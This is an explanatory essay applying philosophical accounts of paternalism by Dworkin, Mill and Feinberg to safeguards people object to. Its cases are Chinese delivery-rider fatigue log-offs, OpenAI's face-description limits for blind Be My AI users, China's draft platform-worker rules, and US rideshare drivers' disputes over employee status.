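# When people reject the AI safeguards meant to protect them

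## What it means to protect someone against their will

AI safeguards are rules or technical limits that developers build into an AI system, or that the law imposes on one, to prevent harm. Some stop one person from using AI to hurt another. Others restrict the people they are meant to protect, and some of those people object.

A food-delivery rider in China who earns by the order may want to work into the night but find that the app has gone offline. Ele.me, one of the country's largest delivery platforms, first prompts riders who have worked long hours to take a break, then imposes a mandatory rest period once they pass a limit that the company regards as safe, according to Yicai's *Chinese Takeout Sites Meituan, Ele.me Step Up Efforts to Prevent Delivery Rider Fatigue*. Ele.me launched these measures nationwide in August 2024. By December, its rival Meituan was piloting its own log-off,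 which preceded the twelve-hour rule described in the next section. Meituan's move followed a public outcry over a 55-year-old rider who collapsed and died in Hangzhou in September 2024, as Caixin's *China’s Food Delivery Giants to Introduce Mandatory Rest Breaks for Riders* (2024) reported. Reminders alone could not stop a determined rider. Yuan, a freelance rider described in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Death of delivery rider highlights concerns over working conditions in gig economy*, could respond to a fatigue reminder by switching to another platform and continuing to work.

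A reminder lets the rider decide whether to keep working, while a forced log-off takes that decision away, at least on that app. The rider is then both the protected person (the one the safeguard exists to keep from harm) and the person being restrained. Whether the platform may override the rider's objection depends on why it interferes and on how far the rider's wish to keep working is a free and informed choice.

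### Dworkin's conditions

Philosophers call protecting someone against their will paternalism. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin defines it by three conditions: X interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy, does so without Y's consent, and does so only because X believes this will improve Y's welfare (or keep it from falling) or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good. All three conditions become harder to apply when software does the interfering.

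A log-off plainly interferes with liberty because it removes a way of earning money. It is less clear whether a chatbot's refusal to answer does. Dworkin says that withholding information clearly interferes with liberty when the person has a right to it. He is less sure about a father who doubts one child's financial sense and leaves the money to a sibling, with instructions to spend it in the first child's interest. The child had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to say what liberty the father took away. A company whose chatbot declines to answer a question about medicines is in a similar position. Whether it has interfered with anyone's liberty depends on what its users have a right to, which nobody can determine by examining the software. Dworkin accepts that "paternalism" is no longer a purely descriptive word when interference depends on a question of rights.

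Consent raises a different problem, because an automated rule treats everyone alike. The same log-off applies to a rider who resents it and a rider who is glad of a reason to stop, but it can be paternalistic only towards a rider who has not consented. Dworkin's condition also covers people who have not objected, such as users who do not know that a filter has trimmed an answer and so have neither agreed nor refused. A rider who must accept a platform's terms of service in order to work has agreed to take the job, but it is a stretch to treat that as consent to each limit the platform later adds. A rider who chose a stopping time in advance and asked the app to enforce it has consented in a much stronger sense.

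The condition about motive has to apply to the people who chose the rule, since a timer has no beliefs about anyone's welfare, and executives, engineers, lawyers and legislators seldom share a single reason. Grill (2018), in *Paternalism by and towards Groups*, points out that people who act together may do so for different reasons, and takes this as some reason not to call actions "paternalistic" at all. Dworkin asks whether the word "only" in the condition is too strong. In his 1972 essay *Paternalism*, he had already had difficulty finding pure cases. Legislators may have required motorcycle helmets purely for the riders' sake, but the Rhode Island Supreme Court upheld such a law on the ground that injured riders might need public support. Dworkin thought the court's reasoning very dubious. Still, almost any restriction will attract a second justification once someone challenges it, so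 a company's published reason for a safeguard is weak evidence of its actual one.

### Mill's harm principle and the unsafe bridge

John Stuart Mill made the classic case against paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859). His harm principle holds that society may compel a competent adult only to prevent harm to other people, and that the adult's own good is never a sufficient reason. Others may still offer advice or try to persuade. Harm to others can justify interference, but does not always do so. Mill gives the example of a competitive examination, where every winner disappoints somebody and nobody has a right to be spared that disappointment.

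Dworkin finds two arguments behind Mill's principle. The first is that people know their own circumstances better than any official does and care more about them, so interference will usually go wrong. This is a factual claim, so evidence can defeat it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, whom Dworkin quotes, complained that Mill gave the average person "too much of the psychology of a middle-aged man", with settled desires that outside influences do not easily stir up. The second argument is that coercing adults for their own good denies that they are independent persons, and that being able to choose is a good even when the choice is a poor one. Dworkin thinks the first argument could support only a presumption against paternalism, and that the second explains why Mill's ban is absolute.

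Children fall outside the principle. Someone who wants to interfere with an adult of sound mind has to justify it, whereas for a child the burden of justification falls on whoever objects. The exemption is easy to stretch, and Mill himself applied it to whole peoples under colonial rule whose societies he called backward. But he refused to apply it to workers in Britain, writing that limiting the number of beer-houses to reduce temptation suits only a society that treats its labouring classes "as children or savages".

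In Mill's best-known example, an official sees someone start across a bridge known to be unsafe and has no time to warn him. Mill says the official may seize the walker and turn him back "without any real infringement of his liberty", because liberty consists in doing what one desires, and the walker does not desire to fall into the river. Later retellings often omit Mill's qualification that when the harm is only a danger and not a certainty, the official should warn the walker and let him go, because only the walker can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. The exceptions are a child, someone delirious, and someone too excited or absorbed to reflect clearly.

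The American philosopher Joel Feinberg turned this example into a general distinction. Soft paternalists think interference is justified only when a choice is not sufficiently informed, competent and free. They would stop the walker to find out whether he knows the bridge is unsafe, and let him cross if he knows and still wants to. Hard paternalists think interference can be justified even when the choice meets all three conditions, so they may sometimes hold the walker back anyway. Feinberg defended the soft view and rejected the hard one.

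Much then depends on voluntariness, the degree to which a choice is informed, competent and free of pressure. Richard Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* lists what lowers it on Feinberg's account: coercion or duress, a mistake about a relevant fact, an emotional state unsuited to clear thinking, faulty reasoning, or lack of care. Few choices are perfect on all of these, so Feinberg asks only that a choice be "voluntary enough", and the standard rises with the size and irreversibility of the possible harm. A choice to risk death therefore needs much more reflection than a choice to skip lunch. The test applies to the person's present choice, not to how they may later feel about it. Young smokers may know that older smokers tend to regret having started, but if their choice now is voluntary enough, the prospect of regret gives a soft paternalist no ground to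 stop them.

Exhaustion impairs judgement, which gives a soft paternalist a reason to make the rider pause long enough to think. It does not obviously justify locking out a rider who has rested, has seen the accident figures and still wants the money. Poverty complicates this, because if needing to pay rent counts as duress, many ordinary decisions about work are not voluntary, and soft paternalism starts to justify nearly everything that hard paternalism does. Logging the rider off also does nothing about the rent. And while Mill's official can question the one person on the bridge, an app's fixed limit applies to every rider, whatever they know.

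Arneson criticizes Feinberg's absolute ban on hard paternalism because some infringements of autonomy are much smaller than others. A seat-belt law and a theocracy that dictates every serious choice both override people for their own good, but the seat-belt law barely reduces a person's control over their life. Where the harm is enormous and the interference slight, Arneson calls it fanaticism to insist on the right to autonomy regardless. Feinberg could partly answer this, since his ban covers only the criminal law and so would not apply to an app's time limit. He also accepted that a government may tax cigarettes partly to discourage smoking. Arneson's objection still supports a demand for proportion, in which the size of the interference matters as much as the size of the risk, and most people who dislike paternalism could accept that.

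### Four purposes of a safeguard

The rider can draw little support from Mill or Feinberg if the log-off was never meant for the rider's own good. A safeguard may also serve other people, a group's shared interest, or the company that provides the system, and one rule may serve several of these at once.

When a platform forces a rider to rest without the rider's agreement because it believes the rider will otherwise fall ill, it meets all of Dworkin's conditions for paternalism. But Yicai also noted that traffic accidents in China had been linked to tired couriers. Riders can accept risks to themselves but not on behalf of pedestrians, so to the extent that the forced log-off protects other people, it falls under the harm principle and is not paternalistic.

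A rule that serves a group's shared interest is easier to mistake for paternalism. Dworkin's example is a law that forbids employees to work more than forty hours a week. Suppose all of them would like shorter hours, but anyone who cuts back alone loses income to those who do not. Because of this collective-action problem, each keeps working long hours, and everyone ends up worse off than under a common limit. As Mill argued in *The Principles of Political Economy*, a binding rule of this kind carries out the workers' own view of what is good for them, which none of them could act on alone, rather than overriding it. This argument holds only if the workers do want the limit. If most of them would rather have the extra hours, the rule needs a different justification, and the usual one is that it is for their own good.

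A company may restrict its users because it fears a lawsuit or a fine. Such a rule fails the motive condition for paternalism, whatever the company calls it in public, but that does not make it acceptable. The rule restricts users for the company's benefit, so the company cannot defend it by pointing to their welfare.

Legislation can make paternalism harder to recognize, because a law on AI may bind the company and not the user. If a statute orders a chatbot company to withhold something for its users' own good, the company may comply only to obey the law, but the limit's purpose is still paternalistic. Dworkin calls this "impure" paternalism. His example is a ban on making cigarettes, which restricts manufacturers to protect smokers, who could avoid the harm themselves if they chose to. A ban on factory pollution is different because the people who breathe the smoke have no such choice.

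### Describing faces to blind users

OpenAI's early limits on describing faces show how one restriction can serve several purposes. In March 2023 the company began working with Be My Eyes, which builds tools for blind and low-vision people, on an assistant called Be My AI. A user takes a photograph, and GPT-4 with vision describes it. The *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), OpenAI's safety report on the model, describes a pilot with nearly 200 blind and low-vision testers that ran until early August. By September the test group had grown to 16,000 people, who asked for about 25,000 descriptions a day.

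During the trial the app stopped describing faces. Jonathan Mosen, a blind chief executive in New Zealand who had used it to tell the shampoo from the shower gel in a hotel bathroom, received a message that faces had been obscured for privacy reasons. He felt entitled to the same information as a sighted person, according to the Deccan Herald's *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces*. David Redmond, who followed the dispute, said other users were furious in Facebook groups, and thought the argument had become "a bit irrational after a certain point". Be My Eyes supported its users' complaint in *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023). It distinguished naming the person in a photo from basic description, and said that without description blind people found it hard to check their own appearance or enjoy family photographs.

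The restriction affected blind users, but OpenAI's reasons for it were mostly to protect other people and to protect the company legally. The system card cites the privacy of the people in the pictures, the laws that govern such data, and the possibility of biased output. The newspaper report adds that Illinois and Europe require companies to get consent before using a person's biometric information, and that OpenAI worried about what the model would say about someone's gender or emotional state.

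Other risks did fall on the users. Testers found that the model made basic errors with great confidence, and one was told about a menu item that did not exist. Be My Eyes told users not to rely on the tool for reading prescriptions, checking for allergens or crossing the street, but it did not block those uses. The danger to users led to a warning, much as Mill recommended in his bridge example, whereas the danger to third parties and to the company led to a block.

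The privacy argument was also weaker when users photographed their own faces, because only their own privacy was at stake and they had asked for the description. A filter that hides every face blocks those descriptions too. OpenAI conceded part of the point in the system card. It said it was designing ways for Be My AI to describe faces without naming anyone, and it listed among its open questions whether visually impaired people should receive special consideration.

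The limits are now much narrower. Be My AI describes faces but does not identify people or give detailed information about them, according to Be My Eyes' *Using Be My AI*. Users in Illinois still get no descriptions of faces, for legal reasons. Strangers have the same interest in privacy in every state, but the company's legal exposure varies, so the Illinois rule is best read as protecting the provider under a law that itself protects other people.

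A paternalistic case for limits has since appeared. *Blind users can use AI models as virtual mirrors* summarises an article by Milagros Costabel, a blind journalist who uses the app to judge her own appearance. Many of the blind people she interviewed found the experience "both empowering and disorienting at once". If a company restricted this use to spare users that disorientation, it would be protecting them from themselves, and the arguments of Mill and Feinberg would apply in full.

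### What people want, and who can say so

An objection to a safeguard is evidence of what a person wants, but there are several kinds of evidence, and they can conflict. A stated preference is what people say they want when asked. Behaviour is what they do, such as switching to another delivery app after a fatigue warning. A considered preference is what they would want after reflecting on the relevant facts, free from exhaustion or pressure. A delivery rider might say in a survey that a limit on hours is a good idea, evade the limit that evening, and be unsure on a day off which of the two to stand by.

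Behaviour looks like the firmest of these, and Mill relied on it. He wrote in *On Liberty* that a person's voluntary choice is evidence that what he chooses is "desirable, or at the least endurable, to him". But someone who works a fourteen-hour day may have shown only that it is endurable given the alternatives. Those alternatives may also be bad enough to have shaped the preference itself, producing what philosophers call an adaptive preference.

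Relying on considered preferences avoids that difficulty but raises another, since somebody has to work out what they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on paternalism distinguishes weak and strong forms. A weak paternalist corrects only people's means, and may make them wear seat belts if they value safety above convenience. A strong paternalist also corrects their ends, and would make motorcyclists wear helmets even if they really prefer feeling the wind to being safer. Designers who appeal to what users "would really want" are claiming to be weak paternalists at most. That claim is credible when they can point to something the user already values, and less credible when the considered preference matches the designers' own. Asking users again once they have rested and seen the facts is a better test than guessing, and a default they can opt out of lets them correct a wrong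 guess.

Groups add a further difficulty because their members disagree. Ele.me alone had more than four million active riders between May 2022 and September 2023, according to TechNode's *Meituan pilots policy to log off overworked delivery riders automatically* (2024), and riders rarely sign formal labour contracts. Meituan said it was listening to feedback from riders, but it is unclear which riders it heard and who chose them. Be My Eyes spoke for "our community" in the dispute over faces. It had good access to its users' views, but it was also OpenAI's partner and depended on OpenAI's model.

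Who may speak for the group depends on what the safeguard is for. If it is for each person's own good, nobody can consent on another's behalf, so a majority vote by riders in favor of the log-off does not mean the rest have agreed. If it protects a shared interest, it needs a common limit, which fails if individuals can leave it at will. Mill accepted that people could regulate their joint affairs by mutual agreement as long as they all still agreed. Once some of them disagree, the limit needs a procedure that can bind a minority fairly, such as a ballot or an elected body with a mandate from the riders. A platform's own survey is a poor substitute. If a safeguard protects outsiders, they need a say too. Blind users, for example, cannot waive the privacy of the strangers in their photographs.

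The reverse is also true, which is a reason against settling such questions by general opinion. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, said in a story carried by the Deccan Herald that the company wanted a two-way conversation with the public about image analysis, and that if people wanted none of it, OpenAI would be "very on board with that". Most of that public can see, so a majority could reject descriptions of faces with almost no effect on itself, and the people who had asked for them would lose them.

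## Delivery riders logged off after twelve hours of work

Meituan's anti-fatigue system counts only the time each day that a rider has an order in hand, not the time spent waiting for work. *“防疲劳”机制实行一年，安全与增收如何兼顾？* (姜 and 甘, 2026), a review of the system's first year in the newspaper *Workers' Daily*, reports that the app reminds riders to rest at eight hours and forces them offline at twelve. A rider who reaches the limit during a delivery may finish it but gets no new orders until the following day, according to TechNode's report on the pilot.

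*Workers' Daily* dates the nationwide rule to December 2024, but a radio report from that month, *外卖骑手收入与工作强度如何平衡* (2024), still described a pilot that had just reached Jiangsu province. The company has since added an earlier reminder. It introduced the current sequence of four, eight and twelve hours in April 2026, after suggestions from riders, according to 人民日报's *按时足额支付报酬、保障休息、提升员工技能 多家平台企业完善新就业形态劳动者权益保障* (2026).

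The limit is looser than it sounds because only time with an order counts. Xiao Zhuo, a Meituan rider in Hangzhou, told the radio reporters that riders plan around it by going online for the breakfast, lunch, dinner and late-night peaks and resting between two and five in the afternoon. A rider who used all twelve hours this way would be out for at least fifteen, and could spend 84 hours a week on deliveries without breaking the rule. The same page of *Workers' Daily* reported that Didi, the ride-hailing company, makes its drivers rest for six hours once they have spent ten hours in service in a 24-hour period. Meituan's rule has no fixed minimum rest, so a rider who hits the limit late in the evening waits only until the next day's count begins.

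Ele.me's rule limits long unbroken stretches of riding, not the day's total. Riders must rest for between ten and twenty minutes, then can go back to work. This is close to what a soft paternalist would allow, since riders still decide how long to work that evening. But the rule does less about exhaustion that builds up over a whole day.

A rider whom Meituan has logged off can usually keep working on another app. Each company's limit applies only to its own app, and neither company's description mentions adding up hours across apps. Global Times' *China seeks public comment for labor protection rules covering flexible workers* (2026) noted that riders often take orders on several platforms at once. Yuan, whose death the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre recorded, worked for both Meituan and Ele.me, so a twelve-hour limit at one of them would have covered only part of his working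 day.

### Who reaches the limit

Few riders work long enough to be logged off, according to Meituan's figures. In the pilot, 0.18% of riders triggered the compulsory rest, and about 80% rode for no more than eight hours a day. Meituan later gave a daily average of 0.54% and said that more than 99% of riders stopped before twelve hours. The later rate is three times the pilot rate, but the two are hard to compare because the pilot rate comes from the early days of a regional trial, while the later one covers the whole country over a longer period that included peak seasons. The share of riders logged off is 57% lower in the low season than in the high season.

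An average of 0.54% means 5,400 log-offs for every million riders at work on a given day. It doesn't show whether the same few thousand riders hit the limit every day or a much larger number hit it now and then. Meituan says the average rider works five to six hours a day, but a courier told Yicai that full-time riders typically work eight to nine. The company's average therefore probably includes many part-timers, and the limit must affect a larger share of the riders who live on this income.

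Meituan's system logged Wan Denghui off more than 200 times in little over a year, and he became well known after posting videos of his working days. He told *Workers' Daily* that money worries had kept him riding, that he had overtaxed his body, and that he now felt less tired and had more time for things he enjoyed. He also said that very few riders worked as he did. His approval deserves some weight because the system restricted him more than almost any other rider. But he gave it afterwards, to a newspaper whose article was broadly favorable to the system, and on those 200-odd days he kept riding until the app stopped him. On Feinberg's test, his later gratitude does not show that his earlier choice to keep riding was involuntary.

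Other riders objected at the time. Xu Pengfei, who manages a Meituan station in Beijing, said that many riders asked him to lift the restriction when the system logged them off during busy periods or bad weather. He could only urge them to rest. Xu welcomed the rule because he had previously had to keep reminding people who rode for days on end to rest, and had worried about them when they ignored him. In the pilot, some riders told the radio reporters that they knew they were overworking but chose to for their livelihood, and that they wanted the platform to consider their needs. Xiao thought that most riders supported the rule, which would have been easy for most of them because they would never work long enough to be logged off.

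Meng Quan, a labor-relations scholar, told *Workers' Daily* that riders needed to start seeing the mechanism as help in pacing a long career. That may be good advice for a rider who has not thought about the risks, but it does not address the objection of one who has and needs the money this month.

### Accidents and earnings

The argument that the limit protects riders depends on whether long hours injure them. In *基础技能数字零工工时与职业伤害*, three labor economists in Beijing, 郑, 詹 and 冯 (2022), studied 9,133 delivery platform riders and found that those who spent more hours taking orders each day were more likely to be injured at work. The result held when the researchers used instrumental variables, a technique for separating the effect of hours from that of other differences between riders. Work pressure was an important reason for the link.

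Some increase is expected because a person who rides for longer has more time in which to crash. The case for a twelve-hour limit depends on whether the thirteenth hour is more dangerous than the fifth. 郑 and colleagues describe the relation as non-linear, which would favor a limit if the risk climbs more steeply late in the day, but not if it levels off. They also found that riders who depended heavily on platform income were less likely to suffer injuries than those who depended on it moderately. This is some evidence against the idea that financial need makes riders reckless, although the heavily dependent riders may simply be more experienced.

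An academic survey of 1,209 riders, cited by TechNode, found that more than a third had been in an accident. Like the Beijing study, it shows that the work is dangerous but doesn't measure the log-off's effect. Measuring that would require comparing accident rates before and after the rule, or between cities that adopted it at different times, while accounting for hours worked on rival apps. Meituan's staggered pilot would have suited such a study.

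Evidence about earnings is mostly anecdotal. The courier who spoke to Yicai expected compulsory breaks to reduce accidents but also cut incomes. TechNode reported that top riders in some of the largest cities could earn more than 10,000 yuan (about $1,370) a month in peak season, often by working over ten hours a day. It also reported that platforms typically raise pay once a rider passes a certain number of orders. Where such bonuses apply, riders may earn more per hour at the end of a long day, and being logged off just short of the threshold is especially costly.

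Zhou Yunchuan, who leads a group of riders in Chongqing, told *Workers' Daily* that the top riders do not succeed by working long hours. He has delivered as many as 143 orders in a day and regularly completes more than 2,000 a month. His record shows that an exceptional rider can do well through speed, but a slower rider may be able to earn more only by working longer.

### Mill on working hours

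Riders as a group might want a limit even if it costs some of them money. Mill's argument for a binding rule on working hours covers this case. In Book V, chapter XI of *The Principles of Political Economy*, he supposes that factory workers could get the same pay, or nearly the same, for nine hours as for ten, and that they are convinced of this. Even so, a worker who stopped at nine hours while others worked ten would lose either the job or a tenth of the wages. A voluntary agreement would also be fragile, because the more people kept to it, the more any one of them could gain by breaking it.

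Mill concluded that workers may need the law to give effect to their "deliberate collective opinion of their own interest". He was illustrating a principle, not recommending a nine-hour law for the Britain of his day.

An invented example illustrates the conditions the argument depends on. Two riders split a fixed 800 yuan of daily orders in proportion to the hours they work. Working 14 hours instead of 12 costs a rider the equivalent of 20 yuan in fatigue.

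| Hours worked | Rider A, net | Rider B, net |
|---|---|---|
| Both work 12 | 400 yuan | 400 yuan |
| A works 14, B works 12 | about 411 yuan | about 369 yuan |
| Both work 14 | 380 yuan | 380 yuan |

If A alone works 14 hours, A takes 14/26 of the orders, or about 431 yuan, and has 411 left after subtracting the cost of fatigue. The longer day leaves A better off whatever B does. A ends up with 411 yuan instead of 400 if B stops at 12 hours, and 380 instead of 369 if B also works 14. B faces the same choice, so both work 14 hours and end up with 380 yuan each, 20 less than if both had stopped at 12. A 12-hour limit gives them the result they would have chosen together. The limit is needed only if fatigue costs each rider less than about 31 yuan, the amount that one rider's extra two hours take from the other. If fatigue cost more than that, neither would want to work the longer day.

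Now suppose that extra hours bring in new orders at the same hourly rate. Twelve hours for 400 yuan is about 33 yuan an hour, so two more hours earn a rider 67 yuan and take nothing from the other rider. Subtracting 20 yuan for fatigue leaves about 47 yuan, which is what the limit costs each rider per day. Mill's argument then fails because both riders prefer 14 hours even when they decide together, so the limit would need a different justification.

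Riders may be unable to tell from their own earnings whether their extra hours bring in new orders or take orders from other riders. If 100 riders shared 40,000 yuan of orders and only one of them moved from 12 hours to 14, that rider would gain about 46 yuan after allowing for fatigue. The gain is almost the same as when the orders are new, because the loss is spread over the 99 other riders at less than one yuan each. A rider who says the limit costs nearly 50 yuan a night could therefore be right, even if having all 100 riders work 14 hours would leave each of them with 380 yuan instead of 400.

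### Shared orders or new ones

Riders in Nanjing gave the most direct evidence for the shared-pool model. They told the radio reporters that most other riders found it easier to get orders once the "order kings", who work more than twelve hours, had gone offline. Other riders would therefore have done at least some of the work that the order kings had been doing.

Zhou described a different competition, in which riders who work harder get higher priority when the platform assigns orders. He said many therefore start early and work longer to protect their position. Priority is relative, so if everyone rides for longer, nobody moves up. That would make the collective-action problem worse than in the example, since long hours today would also bring better orders tomorrow.

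Shanghai's market regulator (上海市市场监督管理局) gave a different account in *对市十六届人大四次会议第0607号代表建议的答复* (2026). It said that Meituan scores riders on activity, service, contribution and safety, and that the safety score has the most effect on dispatch. Riders with poor safety scores get fewer orders or must take training, and those with good ones get priority. The regulator was describing the platform's rules, whereas Zhou was describing how they look to a rider, and neither had tested the algorithm. Practice may also differ between cities. If Zhou is wrong, many riders are exhausting themselves for an advantage that does not exist, and a clear explanation of how dispatch works would help them more than a log-off. If he is right, Meituan could end the competition to work longer by no longer rewarding long hours, without making anyone go offline.

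Research on ride-hailing lends Zhou some support. *新就业形态健康发展视域下平台劳动控制的政治经济学分析* (刘, 张 and 周, 2026), which draws on fieldwork with ride-hailing and taxi drivers in four Chinese cities, reports that ride-hailing drivers commonly worked to maintain their account's standing with the platform, a practice called "raising the account", and that this weakened the link between effort and income. Food delivery may work differently, but Zhou describes the same incentive.

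Peak season looks more like the new-orders model. When demand surges or the weather is bad, there may be more orders than riders can carry, so a rider who works another hour takes little or no work from others. These are also the times when riders asked Xu to lift the restriction. In the low season, when a fixed pool of orders is the better description, the system logs off far fewer people. The limit therefore applies most often when Mill's argument is weakest.

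A further difficulty is that Mill imagined a whole class of workers who would all work longer without a rule, while by Meituan's own figures more than 99% of its riders stop before twelve hours anyway. Suppose B in the example would have stopped at 12 hours without the limit. The limit then lowers A's earnings from 411 yuan to 400 and raises B's from 369 to 400. This may well be a fair way to share the work, and it would explain why the Nanjing riders were pleased. But it benefits B at A's expense, so it does not carry out A's own judgment. Mill's argument best fits the order kings, if they ride late mainly because other order kings do.

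Even these riders would get little assurance from a limit that covers only one company. A rider who obeys it and goes home could lose orders to one who switches to a rival app, and Mill thought workers needed the law precisely to prevent this. The riders also have to want the rule, and the suggestions Meituan says it followed are weak evidence that they do. A vote with separate results for riders who regularly exceed ten hours would be much better evidence.

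### Other people on the road

The case for a limit also rests on the risk of crashes. Zhou told *Workers' Daily* about a team member who took orders into the early hours to earn more, lost control through fatigue, skidded and caused a rear-end collision. The rider had to pay heavy compensation and was off work for three months, missing the busy Spring Festival season. In Shanghai, 117 road accidents in 2017 involved couriers or food-delivery riders, killing nine people and injuring 134, according to Sina Online's *Delivery rider's solution* (2020). These figures cover accidents from every cause, not just fatigue, and do not separate riders from the people they hit.

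The limit falls under Mill's harm principle because exhausted riders can endanger other people, but a rule with this purpose should differ from Meituan's. It should cover all platforms, since a pedestrian is no safer when an exhausted rider switches to Ele.me, and a company that cites public safety will find it hard to defend a limit that applies only to its own app. The rule should also count time that adds to fatigue even when the rider has no order, such as hours spent waiting on a scooter in winter.

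Several proposals would match the limit more closely to actual fatigue. Yuan Zhe, an economist at Zhejiang University, told *Workers' Daily* that platforms should consider how long a rider has gone without a break and how much of the work fell in peak hours or bad weather. They could then check whether late deliveries and complaints increase with hours worked, and set the limit accordingly. Data on late deliveries and complaints are easy to collect, but they reflect the customer's experience, and a rider can be dangerously tired while still delivering on time.

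Yuan Zhe also suggested weekly or monthly limits that riders could spread their hours across. This would answer much of the objection about peak season, since a rider could work 14 hours on a profitable day and fewer later in the week. It would also prevent the 84-hour week that the daily rule permits. But a weekly limit alone would let someone ride through Monday night if they worked less on other days. The danger to other road users is a reason to keep a daily maximum too, perhaps a higher one.

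Smart helmets and wristbands, which Yuan Zhe proposed, could in principle replace a fixed limit on hours with a measurement of the rider's condition. Meituan says it is planning devices that would feed a "health dashboard" and trigger interventions in real time. A reliable sensor would remove one objection to a fixed limit, that it treats rested and exhausted riders alike. But riders would be giving continuous data about their bodies to the company that allocates their work, and they would reasonably want to know whether a bad reading could mean fewer orders the next week. Qiu Zeqi of Peking University would prefer more places to rest and access to medical check-ups, which restrict nobody and help riders who want to stop.

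### China's draft national rules

On October 8, 2026, China's labor ministry published draft rules on the rights of platform workers, prepared jointly by seven government departments. According to *China Unveils First Nationwide Labor Rules to Protect Gig Economy Workers* (Tang, 2026), the 54 articles would be the country's first ministerial regulation specifically for these workers. They would extend basic protections to people who are managed by a platform but do not fully qualify as employees. Public comment closed on November 8, and the draft does not bind companies until the government adopts a final version.

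*外卖员、主播等权益新规* (易, 2026) reported that the provisions on rest would require companies to set and publish reasonable maximum daily and weekly hours. Companies would have to ensure "appropriate" rest after four hours of continuous work. They would also have to set reasonable limits on the number of orders a rider carries at once and the time allowed for each, and they could not use dispatch or bonuses to induce overwork, openly or in disguise. This last rule addresses the cause of the race that Zhou described, and if it worked, fewer riders would want to work a thirteenth hour.

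The draft reportedly leaves the maximum number of hours to each company. A weekly limit would be new for Meituan's riders, but a company that chose a low one could lose riders and deliveries to a competitor that chose a high one. The companies would then face the same problem as the two riders in the example. There are already signs of this. According to *Workers' Daily*, China's internet regulator complained in May 2026 that some platforms were refusing to fix their algorithms unless others did too. A single national maximum, counted across apps, would come much closer to the law Mill had in mind. Analysts cited in CNA's *No easy gig* (2026) also warned that uncertain enforcement, financial pressures and varied working arrangements could limit the impact of the rules.

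*让数千万人走出算法之困，新就业形态迎首部专属规章* (郭, 2026) reports that the ministry consulted workers' representatives, the national trade union federation, platforms and courts on the draft in several rounds from 2025. The draft would let workers negotiate collectively over pay, workloads and performance targets through a union or their own representatives. Such negotiation could give riders a way to form the shared judgment that Mill's argument assumes, if the representatives also speak for riders who want longer hours.

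Under the draft, companies would become liable for harm that riders cause to others while working, and could recover the money only from riders who acted deliberately or with gross negligence. Zhou's team member had to pay for the collision himself. If the company had to pay for most such accidents, it would have its own financial reason to keep tired riders off the road. The log-off would then protect the company as well as the rider and the public, and it would be harder to separate the company's motives for imposing it.

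Article 29 of the draft rules could interfere with the twelve-hour log-off. According to 刘 (2026), in *首部新就业形态保障规章征求意见，能否让骑手走出算法困境？*, the article would require a person to check the facts before a company stops sending a worker orders, bans an account or demands substantial compensation, except in major emergencies involving public safety or the public interest. The drafters probably had punishments in mind, but the log-off also uses an algorithm to stop sending orders, and the reported wording does not exempt it. At Meituan's average log-off rate, staff would have to check about 5,400 cases a day for every million riders at work. The final text could avoid this by exempting working-hour limits that a company has published in advance.

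张 (2026), in *新就业形态劳动者权益保障新规回应哪些关切*, reported that riders who dispute their working hours would be entitled to an answer from a person within 48 hours. A log-off that lasts until the next day would end before that deadline, and the rider would already have missed the busy evening they wanted to work. The right would therefore be more useful to riders who want the rule changed than to those who want to take another order that night.

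## Platform drivers who oppose employee status

China's draft rules would protect platform workers without making them employees. In the United States and Europe, the dispute is largely about employee status, and many of the drivers who would gain that status say they do not want it.

Uber and Lyft drivers work under algorithmic management, in which software offers them trips, prices each one, monitors their work and can suspend their accounts. In most of the United States, the companies treat them as independent contractors, who are in business for themselves. Contractors have no right to a minimum wage, overtime, paid sick leave, safety protections or compensation for injuries at work, according to the Heller School's *Massachusetts Attorney General Announces Lawsuit Against Uber and Lyft* (2020). Employees in Massachusetts were entitled to at least $15 an hour and overtime after 40 hours,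 according to NELP's *Uber and Lyft on Trial for Misclassifying Workers in Massachusetts*.

Pay for every hour matters because drivers spend much of their time waiting. *Two Paths for Rideshare Organizing* (Fong, 2026) cites a median gross pay of $21.92 per hour of driving, from the data company Gridwise. This figure doesn't account for waiting time, fuel or wear on the car. A Californian drivers' union estimates that drivers take home about $6.20 an hour once these are counted. The union is campaigning for higher pay, so its estimate may be too low, but even double that amount would be below California's minimum wage.

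Employing workers directly raises a company's costs by roughly a third, according to an essay in *Logic*, so the platforms would have reason to oppose employee status regardless of what drivers wanted. Drivers who object usually do so because they can now log on for an hour between other commitments and stop when a child falls ill, and they fear that an employer would put them on shifts. Uber's chief legal officer, Tony West, wrote in 2024 of offering benefits "while preserving the flexibility they want". The economist David Weil quotes and disputes that phrase in *The Dangerous Myth of Flexibility* (2026).

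### Proposition 22 and the driver surveys

In 2019 California passed AB5, a law that treats a worker as an employee unless the company passes an "ABC test" by showing that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and runs an independent trade in that kind of work. A ride-hailing company will struggle to show that driving passengers is outside its usual business.

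Uber, Lyft and several delivery companies responded with Proposition 22, a ballot measure that made app-based drivers contractors and gave them fewer benefits than employees get. These include accident insurance, a health-care payment for those who drive enough hours, and a pay floor of 120% of the minimum wage that covers only the time between accepting a trip and completing it. Even the companies' own measure included a restriction like Meituan's. It limits drivers to twelve hours in a day unless they take a six-hour break.

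About 59% of California voters approved Proposition 22 in November 2020. The platform companies spent more than $200 million on the campaign, roughly ten times what their opponents, mainly labor unions, raised. Monthly Review's *Manipulations of Freedom* noted that Uber's market value rose afterwards. The result is weak evidence of what drivers wanted, because the whole electorate voted and far more voters ride in these cars than drive them.

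A trial judge struck the measure down in 2021, an appeal court largely reversed that ruling in 2023, and the California Supreme Court unanimously upheld the measure in July 2024. The deciding question in the final case was whether voters could legislate on workers' compensation, a subject the state constitution assigns to the legislature. The court did not have to decide whether drivers were better off as contractors.

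Surveys of drivers are more relevant, but their wording limits what they can show. In December 2014 a polling firm hired by Uber asked 601 Uber drivers to choose between a steady nine-to-five job with some benefits and a set salary, and a job where they set their own schedule and were their own boss. 73% chose to be their own boss. Only about one in nine invited drivers took part. The question also offered no job with both benefits and a free schedule, so a driver who badly wanted sick pay but could not work nine to five would have been counted as opposing employment.

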